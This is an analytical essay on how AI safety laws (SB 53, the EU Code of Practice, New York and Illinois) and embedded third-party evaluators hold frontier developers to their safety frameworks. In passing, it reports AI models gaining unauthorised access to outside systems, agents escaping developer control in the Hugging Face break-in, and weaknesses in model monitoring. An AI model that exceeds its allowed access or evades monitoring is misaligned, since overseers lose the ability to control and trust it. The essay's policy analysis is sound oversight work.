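SB 53 gives extra protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't use a contract to stop them from reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company, and it can't retaliate against them for doing so.

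Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation, and officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except any report that accuses them. Most companies' voluntary policies are weaker on these points. If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

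The main weakness is that the whistleblower protections cover a narrow group of people. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. At Larkfield, a member of the risk team would be covered, but a sales engineer who noticed that the filter was off probably wouldn't be. Contractors wouldn't be covered as employees.

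The sales engineer could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place and which protects employees who report violations of law to the authorities. SB 53 makes that law more useful because it is now illegal for a company to violate its own framework. But neither law expressly protects an employee who goes to a journalist.

### A firm sentence and a discretionary one

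Suppose Larkfield is large enough for SB 53 to apply and its framework contains these two sentences:

> The filter will run whenever customers can use the model. We may delay a release, where appropriate, if the risk team advises it.

An engineer turns the filter off at launch to speed up the model's answers, and it stays off for nine days. The risk team had advised a delay, but the chief executive launched on schedule.

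| Question | "The filter will be running" | "We may delay a release" |
|---|---|---|
| What does it require? | A working filter at all times after launch | Nothing, since it only permits a delay |
| What did Larkfield do? | Left the filter off for nine days | Launched without a delay |
| What evidence would there be? | System logs | A memo showing what the risk team advised |
| Did Larkfield fail to comply? | Yes | No |
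| What could the penalty be? | Up to $1 million, or more if each day counts | None |

SB 53 can punish only the missing filter as a breach of the framework, even if the missing filter caused no harm and the launch against advice was reckless. The launch would also be a violation if the company changed "may" to "will" in the second sentence and removed "where appropriate".

Even with the discretionary sentence, Larkfield could commit a different violation by lying about how it had used its discretion. Large developers must publish a report with each new frontier model that includes the steps they took to fulfil their framework. If Larkfield reported that its chief executive had carefully considered the risk team's advice, but the chief executive had never opened the memo, the attorney general could sue over the misleading statement. Larkfield could escape liability by showing that the statement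 was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

Many real sentences fall between these two. For example, OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk. The attorney general could argue that particular safeguards were plainly insufficient, but the company's experts would disagree, and the framework contains no figure that a court could use to decide.

### The EU's Code and the AI Office

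The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to belong in this group. A company that signs the chapter agrees to adopt a framework, follow it and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

The Code is much more specific than SB 53 about governance. Signatories must divide up responsibility for risks and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Larkfield's promise of "the resources the role requires" would be easier to test under this rule, because the AI Office could ask for the budget. Signatories must also review their frameworks at least once a year, and the review has to cover any times they didn't follow the framework and why.

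Under the Code, a company that finds a risk unacceptable agrees not to proceed until it has reduced the risk. This resembles a pause commitment that the company has to defend to a regulator. The company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could be too optimistic in setting them.

Reporting deadlines depend on the incident. Signatories send a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death and within fifteen for other serious harms. SB 53 allows fifteen days for most critical safety incidents, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

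The Code is voluntary, and the penalties come from the AI Act. Signatories can use the Code to show that they meet the Act's duties, while other companies have to show this another way. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to use the Commission's powers to demand documents, test models itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, which is close to giving an outside body blocking power. The Commission would probably use this power after a release, when evidence of a problem is clearer but some harm may already have happened.

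The AI Act also allows much larger fines than SB 53. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum under the AI Act is $600 million, while the maximum for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. If a three-week delay would cost Larkfield $30 million, paying a $1 million fine would be cheaper than waiting, even if the fine were certain.

Outsiders cannot see much of the EU process. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office might therefore know who approves a model at Google DeepMind while graders continue to mark the company down for not naming anyone.

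### New York and Illinois

According to DLA Piper (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws are very similar apart from Illinois's audits, and all three require developers to implement, comply with and publish a framework. Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, and adds stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

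Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit of compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

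The annual audits could solve one of California's main problems because they don't depend on a tip from an employee. An auditor would probably have found Larkfield's nine days without a filter. But the audits check whether companies follow their own standards, and an auditor couldn't test Larkfield's compliance with a sentence that says it "may" delay a release.

### The incentive to write less

California law gives lawyers a reason to prefer intentions that begin with "we may" over firm commitments. A company that publishes 20 firm commitments and keeps 19 has broken the law, while an equally careful company that publishes 20 such intentions has not.

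Each law has something to counter this, but the three state laws have less.

| Law | Pressure against vague wording | What a company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Required topics, reasons for material changes, a ban on misleading statements | Describe a weak process accurately |
| RAISE Act | Much the same template | Much the same |
| SB 315 | The same template, with a yearly outside audit | Give the auditor little to test |
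| AI Act and Code | Duties that apply whatever the framework says, and a regulator that reads the full text | Set generous criteria and argue that they are adequate |

The ban on misleading statements may be the most useful part of SB 53 for holding companies to their frameworks. When a company with a vague framework releases a model, it still has to describe what it did, and it can't safely exaggerate. Customers and investors may also want firmer promises than a company's lawyers do.

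xAI's framework gives some evidence of both effects. The company made its emergency steps optional in August 2025, while the bill was before the legislature. The pending law may have contributed, or xAI may simply have wanted more freedom. The one step that has since become firm again is the one where the law imposes a duty of its own, reporting incidents to the authorities.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). SB 53 is narrower and only lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents. Signing the EU's Code doesn't excuse a company from following its own framework in California, which makes the quality of that framework more important.

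### Which document the law enforces

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under California's SB 53. The framework covers many of the same risks as the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but Anthropic still calls the older policy voluntary. SaferAI scored the voluntary policy, so its governance score for Anthropic doesn't apply to the framework that the company put forward for enforcement in California.

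If a Risk Report relies heavily on marginal risk and Anthropic launches the model without the trust's approval, Anthropic would break its voluntary policy. It would also break its compliance framework only if that document requires the same approval or commits Anthropic to following the policy. A grader who gives credit for the trust's veto should therefore check both documents before calling the veto legally enforceable. Because the documents are separate, California's enforcement powers also didn't necessarily change when Anthropic dropped the pause promise from its voluntary policy in February 2026.

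A company has good reasons to keep two documents. It can be more ambitious in a voluntary policy if a missed target won't lead to a fine, and it can change the policy as it learns. But readers are likely to assume that the company's best-known safety promises are now legally enforceable.

The voluntary policy may also be less separate from the legally required framework than it looks. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, so an attorney general could argue that a detailed voluntary policy qualifies whatever the company calls it. Anthropic could reply that the law requires one framework and that it has clearly identified it. Even if Anthropic is right, a false claim about following the voluntary policy might still be illegal, because the ban on misleading statements covers statements about how the company manages catastrophic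 risk.

OpenAI's second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, creates a similar problem. Someone who alleges that OpenAI broke its better-known Preparedness Framework must now also explain why the Preparedness Framework is legally binding.

### The Midas Project's allegation

In February 2026, before OpenAI published the second document, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the company had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* called it "the first launch we are treating as High capability in the Cybersecurity domain". The Midas Project argued that this classification required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place (Fortune, 2026).

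OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its report on the model, OpenAI said it meant to require these extra safeguards only for models that combine high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

The public evidence confirms that OpenAI applied the High classification and that its framework could be read in more than one way. It doesn't establish a violation, and neither a court nor the attorney general appears to have ruled on the allegation. OpenAI had another possible defence, because it classified the model as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. If a court penalised OpenAI after a precautionary classification, it could encourage companies to wait for proof before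 adding safeguards.

SB 53 "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which favours a reading that protects the public. But courts are often reluctant to impose penalties for breaking an unclear rule. A good-faith misreading could protect OpenAI from a claim that it had made misleading statements, but the law has no equivalent exception for failing to follow a framework. If the ambiguity were enough to defeat the case, companies would have even less reason to write clearly.

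A similar dispute followed the Hugging Face break-in. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI as saying it looked "awfully like" an internal model had met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The head of the Midas Project agreed. If they were right, OpenAI could have broken its own rules before any public release, because its safeguards for Critical models apply during development. Astra's later classification as Critical doesn't show whether the models in July had reached the threshold.

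### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in, but the case relies on older laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the state's public nuisance rules and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how safely it tested its models.

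That allegation resembles a breach of a framework, which would itself be a violation under SB 53, but in this case the broken policies help to show that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. A summary in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists claims of nuisance, deception and unfair practices, with no separate claim under SB 53. California may still use OpenAI's framework as evidence, but the suit doesn't appear to depend on it.

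SB 53 did not cover the break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

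A claim that a company broke its own framework wouldn't have to meet that definition. If OpenAI's legally binding framework had promised to keep test models isolated from the internet, failing to do so could have been a violation even if nobody was hurt. Whether California had such a claim depends on the exact wording of the promise, and vague wording would again have helped the company.

The older laws offer more remedies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money, surrender profits, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or 400 times as much. The total under the older laws depends on what the court counts as a violation. The complaint says OpenAI acknowledged losing control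 of its agents more than 80 times. One violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents would bring only $400,000 in penalties. If the court instead found that both defendants had misled 100,000 customers and counted each customer as a separate violation, the penalties could reach $500 million.

The case also shows how hard it is to get evidence. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI replied mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had been transparent and had published detailed technical and independent reports. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major lab had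 identified. The court has not yet ruled on the dispute.

On 12 November, four private advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings about catastrophe and argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. The groups want a court order and don't need the attorney general's permission to seek one under this law, but they couldn't seek civil penalties under SB 53.

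So far, neither California nor the European Commission appears to have fined a developer for breaking a framework. This is only weak evidence that companies have complied, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, and investigators may not hear about a breach. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in implementing its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. An early case over a clear promise would show companies what compliance means, but it might also lead them to make fewer clear promises.

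### When companies promise each other to slow down

Anthropic and its rivals could solve the collective action problem behind Anthropic's decision to drop its pause promise by agreeing to pause together. US competition law makes such an agreement risky, because it prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Slower progress might make AI safer, but it could also give customers a worse product for their money.

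Four subscribers to AI services made this argument in a lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, xAI's successor. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they allege that the companies largely reached an agreement on 12 September. That day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly supported his proposals. The plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July statement by senior AI staff, which described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and called for government support.

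The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation.

The alleged agreement may be the weakest part of their case. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough to support such a claim without facts suggesting they agreed to it. The four executives' support for an essay on the same day might suggest an understanding, or only that they had similar opinions. Evidence of private talks about launch dates would support the claim far more strongly.

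If companies did make an agreement, a safety justification might not protect it under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies could argue that their case is different, especially if they agreed on a specific safety standard instead of a general slowdown, but they would still be taking a legal risk.

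Suppose Larkfield and its rival Brackwater are considering several kinds of promise:

| Promise | Likely position under US competition law |
|---|---|
| Larkfield will pause if its own safeguards are missing | Generally lawful, because it decides alone |
| Larkfield will match its rivals' safeguards | Probably lawful if it acts without their agreement |
| Larkfield and Brackwater will both adopt a test for dangerous capabilities | Depends on the test's purpose and effects |
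| Larkfield will delay if Brackwater promises to do the same | High risk if Brackwater accepts |
| Both ask legislators to require a pause | Generally protected as petitioning the government |

Anthropic's commitments to delay mostly resemble the second promise, since they depend on what rivals do but not on an agreement with them. Competition law therefore gives companies little excuse for leaving unilateral commitments out of their frameworks. It gives them a better excuse for not promising to stop together, which would most directly address the pressure to race.

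Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem in his essay. He thought it would help if the US government mediated safety talks between the companies, or at least issued a narrow waiver to allow them. A law requiring every leading developer to meet the same standard would make an agreement between them unnecessary. The state laws don't do this, because each company can still write a different framework.

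## Reviewers with access inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders mostly depend on people with inside access to learn whether a company follows its framework. In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues proposed that companies commission third-party compliance reviews to check this. Since then, outside evaluators have gained much deeper access to Anthropic and OpenAI, but most of their published work is about the models rather than the people who decide what to do with them.

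### What a compliance review would involve

Homewood and colleagues consider several kinds of reviewer, including the Big Four accounting firms, law firms, consultancies and evaluation organisations such as METR. An accounting firm knows how to check whether people followed a procedure, but it might not notice that staff ran a dangerous-capability test badly. An evaluation organisation probably would notice, but it has less practice at tracing approvals through a large company. One of the paper's three suggested packages pairs the two.

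| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | Also process documents and staff interviews | Also operational and technical evidence |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
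| After a breach | No delay to any action | Certain actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Yearly | Yearly |

Outsiders would learn almost nothing from the minimalist review. If an accounting firm found three breaches, the company would only have to announce that a review had happened. The comprehensive review nearly has blocking power, because some decisions would have to wait until the company fixed any breach. But if the company chose the key areas, it could leave out launch approvals.

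Reviews could also improve compliance directly. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that they may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. A credible report that one developer follows its framework could also give its rivals less excuse to relax their own safeguards.

The main drawbacks of giving reviewers access are the time and money it takes and the security risk. Reviewers may learn about security weaknesses and release dates, and one study the paper cites found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Suggested precautions include vetting reviewers, logging the files they open and keeping sensitive documents in a secure room. These should be enough for most questions about governance, such as who approved a model's release, because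 answering them doesn't require access to the model's weights.

### Passing under a weak framework

A compliance review takes the framework as given. An adequacy review, as Homewood and colleagues call it, assesses whether the framework is good enough for the risks.

| Larkfield's framework | What the reviewer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The Chief Executive will consider the risk team's advice before each launch." | The chief executive read the advice for an hour, then launched against it | Complied |
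| "We will test every model for help with biological weapons." | One tester spent an afternoon on it | Complied |
| "Our safeguards will match those of comparable models." | The only comparable model has none | Complied |
| "We may delay a release where appropriate." | Larkfield has never delayed a release | Nothing to test |

Larkfield passes. Its rival Brackwater has promised ten days of testing and the chief risk officer's signature before every launch. It completes the tests, but the officer signs the morning after the launch, so Brackwater fails. Brackwater did break its commitment, but a customer who saw only the two results would choose Larkfield, which has worse safeguards.

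A reviewer could make a verdict of "passed" less misleading by publishing how many commitments were firm enough to test. If Larkfield's framework had 25 commitments and 22 used discretionary language, "kept all three we could test" would be more informative than "passed".

### METR's October review of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to adequacy reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic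 commented but kept their conclusions.

METR had more material earlier in the year for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and other documents for that review. A reviewer's access can therefore shrink between reviews, even at a company that is generally becoming more open.

Anthropic rated the risk in August as low. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A compliance reviewer should also examine the contractor chats described in that headline, since Anthropic's policy commits it to strong safeguards against biological weapons.

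The METR reviewers' best guess was also that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Jurkovic and colleagues gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report's evidence was far too weak to confidently rule out misalignment.

The reason for a low rating affects how long it will last. Suppose the risk from a model is the chance that it attempts something catastrophic, multiplied by the chance that it is capable of it and the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. Two invented models can have the same risk for different reasons:

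- A capable model with good training and safeguards: 2% × 50% × 10% = 0.1%
- A weak model with poor training and safeguards: 20% × 1% × 50% = 0.1%

If the weak model's successor is as capable as the other model and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5 per cent. A chief executive who saw only the word "low" could approve the successor without realising that the main protection had gone.

Anthropic also had a Claude model review the draft report. The Next Web reports that the model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and spent 24 minutes looking for misrepresentations, omissions and excessive redactions. It could see more of the company than the METR reviewers could, but its review began by acknowledging the conflict of interest.

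### What the public version left out

Jurkovic and colleagues could read some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A grader with only the public version would therefore probably have graded the monitoring too high. The report did include a section on the monitoring's important limitations, but readers can't judge the size of this error without the examples.

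Similar errors are likely elsewhere, even if companies redact honestly. A detailed account of how monitoring failed could help someone evade it, while an account of a success is usually safer to publish. A company that removes only dangerous details may therefore still give the public too favorable a picture.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the report said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

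The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but omitted how close and uncertain that estimate was. A factor of two is sensitive because version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy used a doubling in the pace of AI progress to help define a highly capable model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive private data and agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

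In both cases, the public report gave the same overall rating as the outside reviewers but a misleading impression of the evidence behind it. This is a serious problem for a grader, because whether the company should release its next model depends partly on how good its monitoring is and how close it has come to a threshold. The comparison covers one report from a company that invited scrutiny, so it can't show how misleading other companies' documents are. The report is also about risk, and a public account of who approved a release could be more accurate than this one, or less.

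A company's search of its own records can also miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that this search had missed. The company found those transcripts while assembling material for METR, so preparing for an outside review improved detection before the reviewers read anything.

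### Access at the two companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff employee-like access. According to the Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, though evaluators other than METR have less access and narrower rights to publish.

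OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a specific subject:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models covertly work against their developers.
- METR is assessing misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward.
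- Transluce has six weeks to review some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad risk assessments | A specific subject for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce can't report results on internal-only models |
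| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Ending | Ongoing, but Anthropic controls the access | Apollo and Transluce have fixed terms, and further access needs OpenAI's agreement |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable if a report describes a security flaw that the company needs time to fix. But if a launch goes ahead in the meantime, customers and regulators will learn of the problem too late to influence the decision to launch.

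In September, Sam Altman promised assessors employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's embedded assessment pilot as much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the company hasn't yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

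The pilot has some good protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which requests the company refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also calls its right to explain the limits of its work publicly essential to the agreement. Readers will therefore at least know that evidence is missing, which is more than they can learn from most companies' frameworks.

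Transluce will also give the Safety and Security Committee its complete findings, including results on internal models that it can't publish. This may be the most useful term for governance, because a warning from Transluce would give the directors independent grounds to halt a release. However, the findings may come too late for any particular launch.

### Will anyone examine the decisions?

None of the four subjects announced at OpenAI covers who approves a release, whether anyone can block it or whether the company has followed its framework. For example, Apollo will examine how models behave in internal use, but not whether the right executive approved that use. An assessor might still come across a breach incidentally. The pilot also doesn't cover whether OpenAI would keep its safeguards if a rival dropped its own.

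Publishing such a discovery could be difficult. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, which bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say that it declined. This restriction matters less for a finding about a model, because assessors can often reproduce it with a test. But they may have no test or document to confirm an engineer's claim that an executive ignored the risk team.

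METR's role at Anthropic could cover more of the four questions. Amodei pledged in September that embedded evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents, which clearly includes noncompliance (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). With employee-like access, METR might also see who made a decision, whether the trust's approval was required and how much the company relied on rivals' conduct. But its published reviews so far assess risk, and an explicit instruction to examine decision authority would make that issue harder to overlook.

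Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, it has close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed such ties and works from a building that also hosts staff from AI companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the one at banks, where examiners work alongside employees, but bank examiners represent a regulator that can impose penalties, while METR can only publish.

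Gyges goes too far in dismissing the arrangement, since METR has already published conclusions that Anthropic had reasons to dislike. Publishing can also give directors and regulators evidence they would otherwise lack. But Gyges is right about enforceability. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

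Cotra (2026) raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that there are not yet settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. She thinks it is premature to talk about verification while the field relies on experts' private judgement, and wants more of the evidence to be public. This is a strong argument against treating METR's risk ratings like audited accounts, but it applies much less to checks on governance, such as whether an officer signed before a launch.

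### A public record of decisions

Companies could make their governance easier to grade by publishing a few facts about each major decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies keep a record of consequential decisions and disclose a governance map showing who can approve training or deployment, who can stop it, and when they got that power. Companies would also have to disclose whether anyone had used or tested the power to stop, ideally with an independent observer present.

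Staff would create each record before the company acted on the decision, then add what happened afterwards. An outside supervisor would read it in full, while the public would see a summary. This is how the record of Larkfield's disputed launch might look:

| Part of the record | Public summary | Full record for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Existence of the record | Test results and known weaknesses |
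| Challenge | Yes, overridden | The risk team's memo and the objectors' names |
| Decision | The chief executive's name | The reasons and the rest of the approval chain |
| Chance to stop or reverse it | Not included | Who could withdraw the model and how quickly |
| Outcome | Filter off for nine days after launch | System logs and the investigation |

The summary would answer the question about decision authority and give useful evidence about blocking power. It would help less with noncompliance, unless the company also recorded which commitments applied. To cover competition, the company would need to say whether a rival's conduct had influenced the decision, which should take one sentence.

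Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to count the decisions they recorded, the ones someone challenged, and the ones they changed or stopped as a result. Suppose Larkfield records 40 decisions in a year and staff challenge ten of them. In response, the company changes four, stops one, and overrides the other five challenges. A grader would then know to examine those five, though the figures don't prove that the company was wrong to override them. A report of 40 decisions and no challenges would be as hard to interpret as a year without whistleblower complaints.

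Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of releases a company stops. The number of stopped releases is a poor score on its own because a careful company that fixes problems early may stop fewer releases than a careless one that acts at the last minute.

That number is easy to manipulate. Larkfield could encourage staff to file 30 extra challenges about the wording of its documents, then accept 27 of them. The share of challenges that led to a change would rise from 4 in 10 to 31 in 40, or 78 per cent, while the chief executive continued to override every serious objection. The company could also define "decision" so narrowly that it left out the choice to shorten a test. Counting serious safety objections separately would help, as would publishing a definition of which decisions need a record.

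The proposal poses a limited confidentiality risk because it covers who made a decision, which reveals little about how a model works. An entry could still disclose an unannounced product or launch date, so a company might withhold it for a stated period. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep objectors' names out of the summary, but in a risk team of three, coworkers would guess who objected, so objectors would still need protection from retaliation.

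Lawyers may resist the idea more than engineers do. If Larkfield's model caused harm, a record showing that its chief executive had overridden a warning would be valuable evidence for anyone suing the company. Managers might then ask staff to raise concerns by phone and record only the objections they planned to accept. According to the proposal, a good record would also protect an executive whose reasonable decision turned out badly. But people who don't expect their reasons to withstand scrutiny would still have little incentive to keep an honest record.

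An embedded assessor could check for such omissions without reading everything in the company. METR could choose ten of Anthropic's decisions at random, compare the records with dated messages, and interview the people who objected. It could then publish the number of missing challenges without disclosing what they were about. If a company published such a register without letting anyone check it, graders would have to trust the company's own account.
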